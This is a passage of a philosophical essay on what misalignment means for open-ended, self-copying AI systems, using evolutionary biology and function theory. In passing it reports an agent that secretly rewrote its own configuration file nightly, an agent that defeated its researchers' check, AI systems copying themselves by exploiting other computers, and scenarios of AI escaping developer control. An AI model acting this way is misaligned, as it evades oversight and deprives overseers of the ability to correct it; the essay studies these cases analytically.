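Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2026) argue in *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents*, a position paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, that open-endedness changes what alignment means. On the usual account, a system is aligned if the objective people wrote captures their intent and the system adopts it. In their view, open-ended systems optimise no such fixed objective, so alignment has to concern how the whole process encodes, amplifies and transforms values, rather than whether a system's behaviour matches a preset reward.

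This claim is too broad for the definition they adopt from Hughes and colleagues, under which AlphaGo is open-ended even though it has a preset reward. The claim fits better when restricted to systems whose makers have left the objective open. Even then, some intent remains, because Sheth and colleagues say that designers may encode their values wrongly in the process, which implies that the designers had values to encode.

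Their more useful point is about time. A developer might test a system, find it acceptable and release it, only for it to go on changing. Let M(t) be the observer's state of knowledge after seeing the artifacts up to time t, and A(t′) an artifact that appears later, at t′. An alignment loss, L, measures how badly the artifact fits human values. The observer certifies the artifact as aligned if its expected loss is no higher than some threshold ε. Certification fails if, for some times t < t′ < t*,

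E[L(M(t), A(t′))] ≤ ε and E[L(M(t), A(t*))] > ε.

One artifact can pass while a later one from the same system fails. Suppose the threshold is a loss of 0.1. The version of an agent that appears next week might have a loss of 0.04, and the version that appears next month a loss of 0.5. A certificate that is correct for next week's version would not hold for next month's.

Sheth and colleagues illustrate this with OpenClaw, an AI agent that users can extend with shared "skills". One OpenClaw agent reportedly scheduled a nightly job that added new instructions to SOUL.md, a configuration file that guides its behaviour. People noticed the resulting change in behaviour only two weeks later. Some skills now explicitly allow agents to change their own configuration, prompts and memory without asking the user.

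The example shows how a certificate can go out of date, but it isn't a case of selection without intent. A single agent changed its own file, and the report describes no population of variants copying themselves at different rates. The altered file could also be compared with an earlier version, and users could say whether they wanted the change.

The formula can show that a system has drifted past a limit, but not what the limit should measure, which is the main problem for a system without designers or users. Sheth and colleagues acknowledge that the formula doesn't follow from novelty and learnability alone, because it also needs a notion of alignment with human values. That notion enters through L, which has to be chosen beforehand. For the copying program, L could measure delays in the department that gains from the stored results or in the departments that lose memory, and the same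 variant might pass under one measure and fail under the other. One could even define L as the program's failure to copy itself, and the formula would work just as well.

The formula does meet the demand to fix a standard early, because it uses the observer at time t to judge both artifacts. This matters because Sheth and colleagues also worry that people's values may adapt to what machines produce. A later observer might accept the later artifact only because they had got used to it. But the observer at time t may not understand the later artifact well enough to judge it, and in a novel system that becomes more likely as time passes.

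### Breeders and ecosystems

Researchers disagree about whether AI systems are likely to stop reflecting human intent altogether. Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, argued in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) that AI systems will evolve by natural selection. According to Boudry and Friederich's summary in *The Selfish Machine?*, he expects this to give them the drives for self-preservation, dominance and resources typical of evolved creatures. Boudry writes that, on this view, competition between AI companies already amounts to Darwinian selection.

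Boudry and Friederich reply that the outcome depends on the selection pressures and on who controls reproduction. Under domestication people choose what to copy, whereas under blind selection variants spread by their own success, as happens in feral animals. Companies, regulators and customers all favour AI that is obedient and helpful, so people are currently breeding it to be the opposite of selfish. AI would evolve selfish traits only if people let it reproduce without supervision.

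In April 2026, the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels drew nearly the same distinction under different names. Their paper, *Evolvable AI*, contrasts "breeder" scenarios, in which people impose fitness criteria and control reproduction, with "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises from open environments and control erodes. They argue that selfish copying in ecosystems reliably produces cheating, parasitism and deception, even in very simple systems. Both sides therefore consider blind selection dangerous, but they disagree about how much protection breeding offers and how close current AI is to escaping breeders' control.

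Müller and colleagues see the Darwin Gödel Machine as a technique that brings AI closer to an ecosystem, while Boudry regards it as breeding, because people set the benchmarks that largely determine which agents reproduce. Boudry is right about the published system, since its agents could not change the selection rule. But breeding guarantees only that the breeders have an intent. Agents can still fail to meet it, as one in this system did when it defeated the researchers' check.

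Müller and colleagues also doubt that farm animals are a reassuring comparison. Farmers bred animals for traits such as the colour of their fur or the taste of their milk, which did not affect how well people could control them. Developers select AI for cognitive ability, which might erode that control. Boudry answers that people have made chess programs far stronger than any grandmaster without making them harder to control. This is fair evidence that ability does not automatically lead to disobedience, but a chess program can only play chess, so it provides little evidence about agents that write code and use the internet.

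Another objection is that nobody controls the whole selection process. In passages that Boudry quotes, Müller and colleagues point out that open models are cheap to copy and modify, and that users, hobbyists and competitors all influence which versions spread. A company may select for docility, but a platform may then select for engagement, or an attacker for offensive capability. Boudry responds that selection by many breeders is still breeding. Medieval crops and dog breeds came from many separate and often unconscious decisions. An AI that criminals breed for attacks also serves the criminals' intentions.

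The word "unconscious" weakens this reply, at least for misalignment, because people can determine which variants survive without intending any result. The university's staff do this when they leave well-running machines switched on, which favours one lineage of a program they have never heard of. Even people who select deliberately may produce something none of them wanted if their aims conflict. So whether or not control over copying counts as a kind of endorsement, it doesn't guarantee that there is an intended result the system could fail to match.

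The dispute continued in PNAS in July 2026, when Boudry published a commentary and Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) responded with *Reply to Boudry*. Müller et al. argue that breeding can go wrong because people will have to judge increasingly complex systems by their outward behaviour and may miss rare but catastrophic failures. They add that AI systems have already copied themselves without explicit prompting, exploiting weaknesses in other computers to do so. They accept that evolution did not produce this ability, but think the ability makes a move to the ecosystem scenario possible.

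Boudry replied again in *What Does AI Want?*, an essay that also denies that current AI has goals like those of evolved creatures. Boudry points out that until recently all breeders judged animals and plants by outward traits, without knowing the underlying genetics. This supports calling AI development a form of breeding, but it doesn't answer the worry about missed failures. Ofria also judged his organisms by outward behaviour, and they behaved differently when he wasn't testing them.

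*AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, warns that any imperfect control over reproduction will select most strongly for traits that help variants escape that control, much as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria. Ofria's experiment also gives this warning some support, because his first two tests had this effect. His third attempt worked, but in a small, closed world where he could track every lineage. Boudry accepts that feral AI would be hard to eradicate, but expects an arms race like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, which has gone on for decades without a catastrophe.

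In *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, Rana and Singh (2026) propose that regulators measure how close a system is to evolving by checking whether it can create new instances of itself, pass on changes, generate variation, come under selection pressure and act on its environment. The copying program has all five properties. But Rana and Singh count benchmarks as a selection pressure, along with survival and evasion, so a carefully bred system could have most of these properties too. Their list could show that a system is able to evolve. To tell whether there is still an intent it could fail to meet, one would also need to know who chose the selection pressures and why.

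The developers' original intent might not be enough to define misalignment in a system that people built and then lost control of. Suppose an AI agent escapes from its developers and its descendants copy themselves for thousands of generations. The developers never wanted any escaped copies, so by that standard every descendant is misaligned, including one that sits inactive on an unused disk. The original intent still exists, but it no longer distinguishes dangerous descendants from harmless ones.

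## Whether natural selection has an objective that organisms can fail

If nobody's intention can serve as the standard for an evolved system, fitness is an obvious replacement. Every evolved system descends from variants that copied themselves, so one could treat copying as the objective and call a system misaligned when it pursues something else. Some people already say that humans are misaligned with evolution, because evolution optimised them to pass on their genes and they invented contraception.

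This assumes that natural selection has an objective in roughly the way a training run does. Nobody wrote such an objective down, so people can only infer it from what selection does, much as they can infer a thermostat's setting from where the temperature settles. If selection always raised fitness, or always settled where fitness was highest, that would be a good reason to call fitness its objective.

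### What selection does to fitness

Biologists often picture evolution as hill climbing. In the geneticist Sewall Wright's "adaptive landscape", each location is a possible mix of genes in a population, and its height is the population's mean fitness. Selection moves the population uphill until it reaches a peak.

Birch (2016) points out in *Natural selection and the maximization of fitness* that this picture combines two claims. The first is that selection reliably moves a population towards higher mean fitness. The second is that a population is at a stable resting point if and only if its mean fitness is at a maximum. Neither claim implies the other. Mean fitness might always rise but stop short of a maximum, or maxima might be the only stable resting points even though selection rarely takes populations to them.

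Both claims hold in some simple models, for instance when a single gene affects survival, mating is random, and a variant's fitness doesn't depend on how common it is. The Prisoner's Dilemma, a standard example from game theory, shows how both can fail when fitness does depend on how common a variant is.

Suppose individuals meet in random pairs, and each one either cooperates or defects. Two cooperators leave 3 offspring each, and two defectors leave 1 each. When a defector meets a cooperator, the defector leaves 5 and the cooperator none. Offspring behave like their parents. As in *An optimal strategy to solve the Prisoner's Dilemma*, we can find each type's fitness by weighting its payoffs by the chance of meeting each kind of partner. If x is the share of cooperators, then

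cooperators' fitness = 3x + 0(1 − x) = 3x

defectors' fitness = 5x + 1(1 − x) = 1 + 4x.

The defectors' lead is 1 + x, which is positive for every possible x, so their share grows until hardly any cooperators remain. The population's mean fitness is

x(3x) + (1 − x)(1 + 4x) = 1 + 3x − x².

This falls from 3 when everyone cooperates to 1 when everyone defects, and it never rises on the way.

| Share of cooperators | Cooperators' fitness | Defectors' fitness | Mean fitness |
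|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2.7 | 4.6 | 2.89 |
| 50% | 1.5 | 3.0 | 2.25 |
| 10% | 0.3 | 1.4 | 1.29 |
| 0% | none left | 1.0 | 1.00 |

Selection is the only thing changing this population, yet mean fitness falls until it reaches its lowest possible value. The population can't easily recover, because a lone cooperator among defectors leaves no offspring. If two defectors left 0.9 offspring each instead of 1, selection would favour defectors just as consistently, and the population would die out.

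Selection can lower average fitness in real populations as well as in mathematical models. *The impact of random frequency-dependent mutations on the average population fitness* cites an experiment on φ6, a virus that infects bacteria. One form of the virus outcompeted another while it was rare, but average fitness fell once it had taken over. Trees may be a more familiar example. A bush that grows a trunk gains by shading its neighbours, but once every plant has a trunk, they all spend energy on wood that could have gone into fruit. *How frequency‐dependent selection affects population fitness, maladaptation and evolutionary rescue* credits Wright with recognising that selection can lower average fitness when a variant's fitness depends on how common it is.

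The copying program could decline in the same way. A variant that took memory from other copies would spread, and once every copy did this, they might all copy themselves more slowly than their ancestors did.

### Fisher's theorem and the individual

A famous result seems to contradict all this. In 1930 the statistician and geneticist Ronald Fisher published what he called the fundamental theorem of natural selection. Harris derives a simple version, for a population without mutation in which each type has a fixed fitness:

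change in mean fitness = variance in fitness ÷ mean fitness.

Variance is never negative, so mean fitness can never fall.

But in the Prisoner's Dilemma, the types don't have fixed fitnesses. When 90% of the population cooperates, the variance in fitness is about 0.32, and the formula gives a rise in mean fitness of about 0.11. That would be correct if cooperators kept leaving 2.7 offspring and defectors 4.6. But after one round of selection only about 84% of the population cooperates, so everyone meets more defectors, which lowers the mean by about 0.19. Overall, mean fitness falls from 2.89 to about 2.82.

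*The purpose of adaptation* (Gardner, 2017) attributes only the rise in mean fitness to natural selection, and the fall to a deteriorating social environment. On this reading, Fisher's theorem is exactly true, and a fall in mean fitness refutes only the idea that adaptation works for the good of the species. Individuals still look as if their purpose were to maximise their own fitness. Gardner adds that viewing individuals this way correctly predicts that such a population will evolve towards selfishness.

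Birch doubts that the rise and the loss can be separated like this, because selection causes both. By making defectors more common, it worsens everyone's environment. Birch's *Fitness maximization* compares this to pushing the population uphill with one hand while reshaping the landscape with the other. I think Birch explains the cause better, but both sides agree that mean fitness can fall from one generation to the next, which makes it a poor candidate for selection's objective.

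Gardner's view suggests another candidate, the individual's fitness. This works well in the example. Once everyone defects, no individual can do better while the others keep defecting, since switching to cooperation would leave it with no offspring instead of one. Game theorists call this a Nash equilibrium.

Even so, selection doesn't always produce individuals that maximise their own fitness. Birch's example is sickle-cell anaemia. People with one copy of the sickle-cell gene variant resist malaria, but people with two copies develop the disease. Where malaria is common, selection keeps the variant at a low, stable frequency, so every generation includes some people with anaemia and many without resistance. The biologist Peter Hammerstein compared evolution to a streetcar that makes temporary stops like this one before reaching a final stop where individuals maximise their fitness. A new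 mutation might, for example, give resistance without the disease. But Birch notes that reaching the final stop depends on how often useful mutations appear and whether the environment stays the same for long enough.

Mutation can also prevent the fittest type from winning, as in an effect Harris describes called "survival of the flattest". If nearly all small changes to a very fit type are harmful, frequent mutation will ruin most of its offspring. A less fit type that tolerates changes can outlast it, as experiments with viruses have confirmed. In Harris's own model, where AI systems design their successors, fitness can even fall towards zero. If each system designs only one kind of successor, there are no rivals to select among, and each can be less fit than the one before.

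A process can have an objective without achieving it. A badly tuned training run can increase its loss, but we still know its objective because people wrote the loss. Nobody wrote an objective for natural selection, so the evidence for one was supposed to come from what the process does, and it doesn't reliably maximise any of these quantities. Birch suggests looking instead for principles that hold under certain conditions, and then checking whether a particular trait evolved under them. Such principles may explain much of biology, but they don't give selection a general objective.

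### Are humans misaligned with evolution?

The argument about humans can still hold given this conclusion if it is worded carefully. In *Humans aren't fitness maximizers*, the AI safety researcher Nate Soares (posting as So8res, 2022) claims only that humans don't pursue genetic fitness and that they regularly give some of it up for other things they value.

Soares asks readers to imagine an offer to replace their enjoyment of beautiful scenery and art with a mechanism that does the same useful work more efficiently, such as leading them to safe places with plenty of food. Someone who cared only about genetic fitness would accept, but Soares would refuse and expects most readers to do the same. Similarly, parents would probably still love their children if the children moved to silicon and no longer had genomes.

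Soares uses an analogy with human evolution to warn about AI. He argues that a process can select strongly for one thing and produce a mind that cares about another. He agrees that evolution can't want anything, and he doesn't accuse humans of disobeying it. The argument is still in use, and Soares told the podcast Clearer Thinking that the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* also uses the analogy.

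Jacob Cannell (2023), in *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)*, reaches the opposite conclusion. Cannell scores a species roughly by how many copies of its defining genes exist, and humans score more than 10,000 times as high as a typical great ape species. Cannell argues that individuals don't need to think about their genes, because evolution produced a mixture of drives that works well for the species as a whole.

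Cannell also says that failure would have looked like a species becoming so intelligent that it stopped reproducing and died out. If this had happened often, archaeologists might have found traces, such as signs of intelligent dinosaurs that suddenly died out or the ruins of cities built by early relatives of elephants, but they have found none.

Cannell deserves credit for using a standard that a species could fail. However, the absence of ruins is weak evidence, because it may only mean that species capable of building cities rarely evolve. The evidence is also biased, as Cannell acknowledges, because humans couldn't discuss the question if their ancestors had died out in this way.

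A more serious problem is the choice of score. In *Are humans misaligned with evolution?*, a dialogue with Cannell from October 2023, a writer posting as TekhneMakre argues that human evolution mostly favoured genes that became more common relative to their rivals. The total number of copies is a different matter. An example in the comments on Cannell's essay shows how the two can conflict:

- Carriers of gene A reproduce slightly more than other members of the species, but each copy of A makes every member reproduce slightly less.
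- Carriers of gene B reproduce slightly less than others, but each copy of B makes every member reproduce slightly more.

Gene A spreads through the whole species and gene B disappears, even if the species then dies out. Gene A is much like a gene for defecting in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Cannell replies that selection also acts on groups and species, where a gene like A is a disadvantage. TekhneMakre agrees that such selection exists but considers it far weaker than selection among genes within a species.

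Cannell regards the choice of measure as a quibble, arguing that humans are a success by any reasonable one. But if the measure is relative frequency within the species, humanity as a whole can't succeed or fail, because the shares of the competing variants at any given place in the genome add up to 100% whether there are a thousand humans or eight billion. Population size therefore can't show that humans are aligned by this measure.

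By the end of the dialogue, TekhneMakre no longer thinks it makes much sense to call humans misaligned with evolution, because evolution isn't an agent with goals for the future. TekhneMakre suggests distinguishing two kinds of misalignment. An agent is "values-misaligned" with its maker if the maker is also an agent and the new agent tramples on the maker's goals. It is "selection-misaligned" if a process selected strongly for one thing but the agent pursues another. TekhneMakre considers humans selection-misaligned with the evolution of their own lineage.

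Selection-misalignment is a promising concept for systems without designers because it doesn't depend on anyone's intentions, but applying it requires saying what the process selected for.

### Fitness or the traits it favoured

Peppered moths show why it is hard to say whether natural selection has an objective. In English cities blackened by soot, dark moths became common because birds found them harder to see. When the air became cleaner, pale moths became common again. One could say that selection favoured fitness throughout, or that it favoured dark moths and later pale ones. On the second description, fitness is only a measure of how strongly selection favours a trait at a particular time, not the objective of selection.

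Suppose a breeder prefers pale moths and lets all of them breed, but lets only half of the dark ones breed. Other things being equal, pale moths then have twice the fitness of dark moths. It would be odd to say that the breeder is selecting for fitness, because dark moths would have been fitter if the breeder had preferred them. The same arithmetic applies when birds, rather than a breeder, determine which moths survive to breed.

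If selection favours particular traits, humans may have departed from what it favours much less than contraception suggests. They still act on inherited desires for sex, children, food, company and many other things. Foraging peoples weighed children against other concerns and limited the size of their families long before modern contraception, sometimes by infanticide.

But the comparison with the breeder has a weakness. A breeder's taste explains why pale moths are fitter, whereas in nature a colour spreads because it helps moths survive and reproduce. When soot changed which colour helped, it also changed which colour spread. This makes fitness look more like the target than any particular colour.

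One could answer by describing a more complicated trait, such as being dark where trees are sooty and pale where they are clean. With enough such conditions, a list of favoured traits would match fitness in every environment the lineage ever encountered. The two would then differ only in new environments, such as one with reliable contraception. The history of selection fits both, so we can't use it to decide which one to extend to a new environment. A similar ambiguity arises in training when several goals fit the same data, but in that case people can ask the designers which goal they meant.

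The verdict on a particular person therefore depends on which standard we choose. Take a woman who uses contraception, has one child instead of two, and spends the time she saves helping her full sister raise a larger family. Gardner defines inclusive fitness as an individual's own reproductive success, minus the effects of other people's actions on it, plus the effects of the individual's actions on relatives, weighted by how closely they are related. Full sisters have a relatedness of one half. If the woman's help allows her sister to raise three extra children, the net effect on her inclusive fitness is

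−1 + ½ × 3 = +0.5.

If her help leads to only one extra child, the net effect is −0.5. Contraception alone doesn't settle the matter, even under this standard.

| Standard | What it judges | Verdict in this case |
|---|---|---|
| Inclusive fitness | The individual | She does better than by having the second child if her sister raises more than two extra children, and worse if fewer |
| Gene frequency | Competing gene variants | None on the woman herself; variants that lead people to have fewer surviving relatives tend to become rarer |
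| Traits favoured in ancestral environments | Desires and dispositions | She passes, because she still cares for children and kin |
| Number of humans | The species | None on the woman herself; the species passes |

A gene variant can even become more common while harming the organism that carries it, so a gene may count as succeeding while its carrier counts as failing. The standard based on ancestral traits resembles what philosophers call a selected-effect function, which defines what a trait is for by the effects that explain why past selection kept it. This standard depends on each trait's history and doesn't require selection to have a single overall objective.

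### When departing from selection is good

Even if everyone agreed on a measure of fitness, they would still need a reason to care whether a system matched it. Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman separate the incentive driving a search from the goals of the agents it produces. They give a reason not to care, arguing that nearly everything of moral worth came from humans going beyond evolution's incentive to survive and reproduce.

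Ecoffet and colleagues point out that the ability to reason initially helped humans survive and reproduce. Humans later used it to ask where their desires came from and whether to follow them, and they built cultures and institutions with other aims. Ecoffet and colleagues say that people, on reflection, value things like creativity, love, justice and the flourishing of sentient life, which a society devoted only to maximising reproduction would eliminate as inefficient. They conclude that people who run open-ended searches may sometimes want the resulting agents to outgrow the search's incentive, whereas AI safety research usually tries to keep an agent's incentives in line with those its designers chose.

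"Nearly everything" is probably too strong. Parents' love for their children and people's willingness to help relatives are also valuable, and both plausibly became common because they helped genes spread. A safer claim is that much of what people value goes beyond what reproduction requires, and that some of it conflicts with reproduction.

People can reasonably judge these departures from fitness by what they value, although one could suspect circularity because the people who praise the departures are themselves the result of them. A creature that cared only about copying its genes would regard justice as a waste of effort, but a defender of fitness as a standard would have to explain why people should defer to that creature. The fact that selection produced humans doesn't explain why they should.

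The argument also doesn't show that departing from selection is always good, because whether something increases fitness is a separate question from whether it is good. Ecoffet and colleagues note that in rich countries more people die from obesity or drug addiction than from starvation, because desires that once helped people survive no longer do. Doing what selection favors can also be bad. Cannell gives the example of men who committed crimes to father more children through sperm donation. TekhneMakre accepts that some of them probably were pursuing genetic fitness, which few people would see as a reason to admire them.

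Fitness does well on some of the four tests for a standard. It doesn't require intentions, because it depends only on facts about copying. Individual variants can fail it, as most altered copies of the copying program did when they stopped working. People can also set it before they know the outcome, by choosing the measure, the population and the time span. If they don't, each side can pick a measure that supports its verdict, as in the debate over humans.

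Fitness, used as the standard, fails the remaining test, which is to count as failures the cases that people have reason to care about. The lineage of the copying program that fills other departments' memory does well by this standard. A variant that released memory whenever somebody's job needed it, and left fewer copies as a result, would count as a failure. Reversing the standard, so that departures from fitness counted as successes, wouldn't help, because a copy that crashes as soon as it starts would then do as well as one that makes room for other people's work.

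## Functions fixed by the history of selection

A trait can have a function even if selection as a whole has no objective. The heart pumps blood and also makes a thumping sound, but biologists regard only the pumping as its function. They also say a heart that can't pump is malfunctioning, although nobody designed it. If such statements are literally true, selection alone can give a system a standard it may fail to meet.

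### How a trait can malfunction without a designer

To explain what makes these statements true, the philosophers Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander developed the selected-effects theory, under which a trait's function is to produce the effects that led past selection to keep it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) quotes Neander's definition for physiology. An item in an organism has the function of doing Z if earlier items of its type did Z, and if doing Z contributed to the inclusive fitness of the organism's ancestors and thereby caused natural selection to favour the genes that produce the item.

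Ancestral animals whose hearts pumped blood well left more offspring, so the genes for such hearts spread. Their hearts also thumped, but the thumping didn't help them reproduce, so it is a side effect.

A trait's past effects can help explain why it exists now, though its future effects can't. Garson (2016), in *A Generalized Selected Effects Theory of Function*, gives the example of zebra stripes, which some biologists think deter biting flies. On this view, striped zebras outreproduced others because their stripes deterred flies, which helps explain why zebras have stripes now. Stripes also entertain tourists on safari, but that effect doesn't explain why zebras have them.

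A trait's function therefore depends on the trait's past, so a trait can have a function that its present condition prevents it from performing. A pineal gland too damaged to secrete melatonin, for instance, still has the function of secreting it. The main rival theory has trouble with such cases because it defines a part's function as what the part contributes to some activity of the whole system. On that definition, a part that contributes nothing seems to have no function that it could fail to perform.

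This standard is purely descriptive. Defenders of the theory agree that "this heart ought to pump" doesn't follow from "the function of this heart is to pump" without a further premise, such as that its owner wants to live. Garson likewise calls functions "normative" only in the sense that malfunction is possible, which doesn't involve values or ethics.

Functions can also change. Selection shaped the forelimbs of penguins' distant ancestors for flight, but their flippers are no longer for flying. Some versions of the theory therefore count only recent selection, including the continual removal of harmful mutations.

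### Selection without reproduction

Millikan and Neander limit functions to things that reproduce or are copied. Garson considers this restriction arbitrary, because a thing can also outcompete its rivals by lasting longer.

Garson's main example is the synapse, a connection between nerve cells. Synapses don't reproduce, but several may compete for the same target until only one remains. In the 1960s, researchers deprived newborn kittens of sight in one eye. Over the next few months, most cells in part of the visual cortex came to respond only to the other eye, and they still did after the deprived eye could see again. Disuse alone couldn't explain this, because kittens deprived of sight in both eyes still had cells that responded to both. Connections from the working eye had apparently driven out the others. Garson concludes that the surviving connections acquired the function of carrying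 visual information, because the brain retained them for doing that.

On Garson's generalised theory, a trait's function is an activity that caused it to outreproduce or outlast its rivals within a population. The population requirement is meant to exclude cases like rocks on a beach, where hard rocks outlast soft ones but nobody thinks a rock malfunctions when it wears away. Scattered rocks don't form a population, Garson argued, because they have no effect on how long the others last. Rocks in a pile do affect each other by rubbing together in the waves, so Garson added that each member of a population must interact with many of the others. In a pyramid of ten rocks, only 18 of the 45 possible pairs touch, a proportion of 0.4.

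Critics then proposed putting the rocks in a tumbler, where they would all collide. In a later paper, Garson accepted that the definition needed changing. His revised definition requires members of a population to be of the same type and to use common resources, so that each affects the others' ability to use them. Rocks in a tumbler don't share resources in this way, but synapses share a target and copies of the copying program share memory.

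This extension matters for trained networks because their parts don't have offspring. If developers remove the connections that contribute least, the remaining ones could have functions in Garson's sense, provided they were competing for a limited number of places. A whole network could also have a function in this sense if developers kept it because it did best out of ten on a test.

### A proposal and four hard cases

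The theory suggests a definition of misalignment that mentions no designer: a selected system is misaligned when it fails to do what selection kept its ancestors for doing. (Under Garson's extension, earlier states of the same system can take the place of ancestors.)

Strictly, the theory gives functions to traits, such as a zebra's stripes, and not to whole organisms, so anyone who uses the definition must say which trait has failed. A single trait can also have conflicting functions. Garson's example is the brain's reward system, which evolved to pursue things like food and sex but can learn to pursue cocaine instead. Garson regards such conflicts as an interesting consequence of the theory, but they are more awkward for the proposed definition, because a trait with two incompatible functions would be misaligned whatever it did.

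Parasites are another difficulty, because their parts can work perfectly while harming the host. A tapeworm's hooks fasten it to its host's gut because earlier hooks did so and helped tapeworms survive, so by this definition the hooks are aligned, however ill the host becomes. Garson suspects that the theory also extends to transposable elements, stretches of "selfish" DNA that copy themselves along the chromosomes. If it does, an element could be performing its function even while its copying harms the organism. Using the host's functions as the standard would not make the tapeworm misaligned, because when the tapeworm prevents the gut from doing its job, it is the gut that fails.

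A trait can also go wrong because its surroundings have changed. The philosopher Fred Dretske discussed ocean bacteria that contain tiny magnets. The magnets draw them towards magnetic north, which in their habitat leads down to sediment with little oxygen, where they can live. Someone who holds a bar magnet nearby can lead them upwards to their death. The magnets have then failed if their function is to find such sediment, but not if it is to follow the local magnetic field. Either way, nothing inside the bacteria is broken. The agent that learned to visit coloured spheres by following an expert was in much the same position once researchers replaced the expert, except that the researchers knew which goal they had intended.

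The third case is a duplicate with no history. In 1987 the philosopher Donald Davidson imagined particles colliding by chance and forming an exact replica of him, called Swampman. Swampman has no ancestors, and nobody copied him from Davidson, so on the selected-effects theory his heart has no function and can't malfunction, even if it stops. The proposed definition likewise implies that he can't be misaligned.

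Some defenders accept this result. Neander argues that people see functions in Swampman out of habit, because in nature anything so intricately organised comes from a process of selection or design. Defenders also suggest that having a function may depend on a hidden history, just as chemists discovered that being water depends on a hidden structure.

Ramana, Steve and John discuss the problem with AI alignment in mind in *Dialogue on What It Means For Something to Have A Function/Purpose*. Ramana objects that a swamp heart still pumps. Evolution explains how something so unlikely came to exist, but Ramana wants to know what about the heart itself gives it a function. John suggests looking for signs of optimisation in the heart's present structure. On this view, an object is well described as optimised for an objective, whatever its history, if the shortest program that generates it includes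 an instruction to maximise that objective. Steve likes the idea but points out that physics and a rock's initial conditions also give a very short description of the rock, which has no purpose.

Evolution regularly produces a less extreme version of the Swampman problem. Roloff notes in *The Indispensability of Relational, Adapted, and Derived Proper Functions* that the first occurrence of a new trait usually has no function, because selection hasn't yet acted on it. If a copying error made one copy of the copying program delete people's files, the deletion would have no function and so couldn't be a malfunction.

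Roloff defends Millikan's exception for the products of mechanisms that already have functions. Suppose a chameleon's skin has the function of matching whatever the animal sits on. If the chameleon sits on something of a colour no ancestor encountered, its skin may turn a new colour. That colour still has the function of hiding the chameleon, because it derives this function from the mechanism that produced it.

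The last hard case is a frog that snaps at small, dark, moving things, most of which are edible. Philosophers disagree about what its visual signal should match. Millikan says frog food, because snapping fed the frog's ancestors only when the signal coincided with food. Neander says small, dark, moving things, because a frog's eyes can't detect nutritional value and selection can't have favoured a sensitivity that frogs never had. Manolo Martínez suggests something closer to "fly", the natural kind that explains why those features so often occur together.

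| What the signal should match | Snaps at a rolling pellet | Snaps at a small dark beetle it can eat | Snaps at an experimenter's hand after brain damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frog food (Millikan) | Mistake | Success | Mistake |
| Small, dark, moving things (Neander) | Success | Success | Mistake |
| Flies (Martínez) | Mistake | Mistake | Mistake |

More facts about the frog's past wouldn't settle the disagreement, because all three positions are consistent with the same history. This weakens function as a standard that people can fix in advance. Although the history is complete before the frog snaps at the pellet, someone who waits until afterwards to describe the function can still choose whether the snap counts as a mistake.

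### Applying the theory to neural networks

Philosophers have applied function theory to neural networks mainly to ask whether a network's outputs or internal states mean anything. A state can misrepresent the world only if there is something it should match, and a history of selection might determine what that is. In *Making AI Intelligible*, Cappelen and Dever (2021) imagine SmartCredit, a network that assigns credit scores. The same starting program could have learned to predict political affiliation if it had been trained on different data, so its training history is a natural place to look for what its outputs mean.

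Language models didn't evolve biologically, but Nicholas Shea's version of the theory doesn't require this, which is why *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) finds it useful. In Shea's account, three processes can stabilise a system's behaviour: natural selection, contribution to the system's own persistence, and learning from feedback. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) uses this idea to infer from a language model's training what counts as success for it. Training usually begins with predicting the next token (a word or part of a word). Some models then learn from a reward model, which stands in for human reviewers.

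Later stages of training may replace a model's earlier function. *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors* (2024) compares language models to Play-Doh, which was a wallpaper cleaner but became a toy after children started playing with it. Even so, a history of selection can still fit more than one function. If reviewers preferred both helpful answers and answers that merely flattered them, the model's function could be to help people, to please them or to score well with the reward model.

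The words a model produces may have functions that don't depend on how the model was trained. *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* (2024) applies Millikan's view that a linguistic device gets its function from its reproductive history. The imperative mood, for example, has the function of getting hearers to comply, and it got that function from the history of human language.

Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, treat training as a kind of selection. They argue that a particular configuration of a model's weights, its internal numbers, gets its function from its role in reducing the loss. They consider the objection that mutations are random, whereas gradient descent moves the weights in the direction that lowers the loss. They reply that this difference is irrelevant because both are optimisation processes that give a clear sense of a goal and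 of normal and abnormal ways to pursue it.

They are right that randomness is irrelevant. Neither Neander's definition nor Garson's specifies where new variants come from. If organisms produced more useful mutations than harmful ones, the resulting traits would still have functions as long as selection kept them for their effects. The appeal to a goal is less convincing for undesigned systems, because the goal in training is the loss that people wrote, and natural selection has no comparable general objective.

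A more serious difference is that gradient descent usually involves no selection among rivals, because the alternatives to each update never exist. Garson discusses a similar case in the brain. According to Hebb's rule, the connection between two nerve cells grows stronger when one frequently activates the other, even if the connection has no competitors. Garson holds that this strengthening alone creates no new functions, because no selection takes place.

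Unlike Hebb's rule, which strengthens a connection whether or not the result is useful, gradient descent changes a weight because of the effect on the loss. A good explanation of a weight's present value is therefore that changes toward that value lowered the loss. Garson extended the theory to synapses because it offered explanations of this kind, and the same reasoning could justify dropping the requirement of a population. But then rocks become a problem again, because a rock's hardness also explains why it is still there. Shea's account avoids part of this difficulty by naming learning from feedback as one of the processes that can create functions. Gradient descent probably creates functions in Shea's sense but not in Garson's, unless developers also choose among several networks.

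Reinforcement learning, where a system tries different outputs and receives rewards, is closer to what Garson describes. Garson accepts that trial and error creates functions. If an animal tries running, jumping and pulling a lever, and only the lever brings food, it comes to pull the lever more often than it runs or jumps. In *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, Butlin (2022) also separates reinforcement learning from supervised learning, in which a system learns from examples of correct answers. He argues that reinforcement learning is sensitive to what outputs are useful for, and that only systems trained this way are agents.

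Millikan's exception for new products could also give trained networks functions, but this solution depends on a designer. A training program whose function is to produce good predictors could pass a function on to the network, much as a chameleon's skin passes one on to a new colour. The training program, though, got its own function from the people who wrote it.

### Malfunction compared with misalignment

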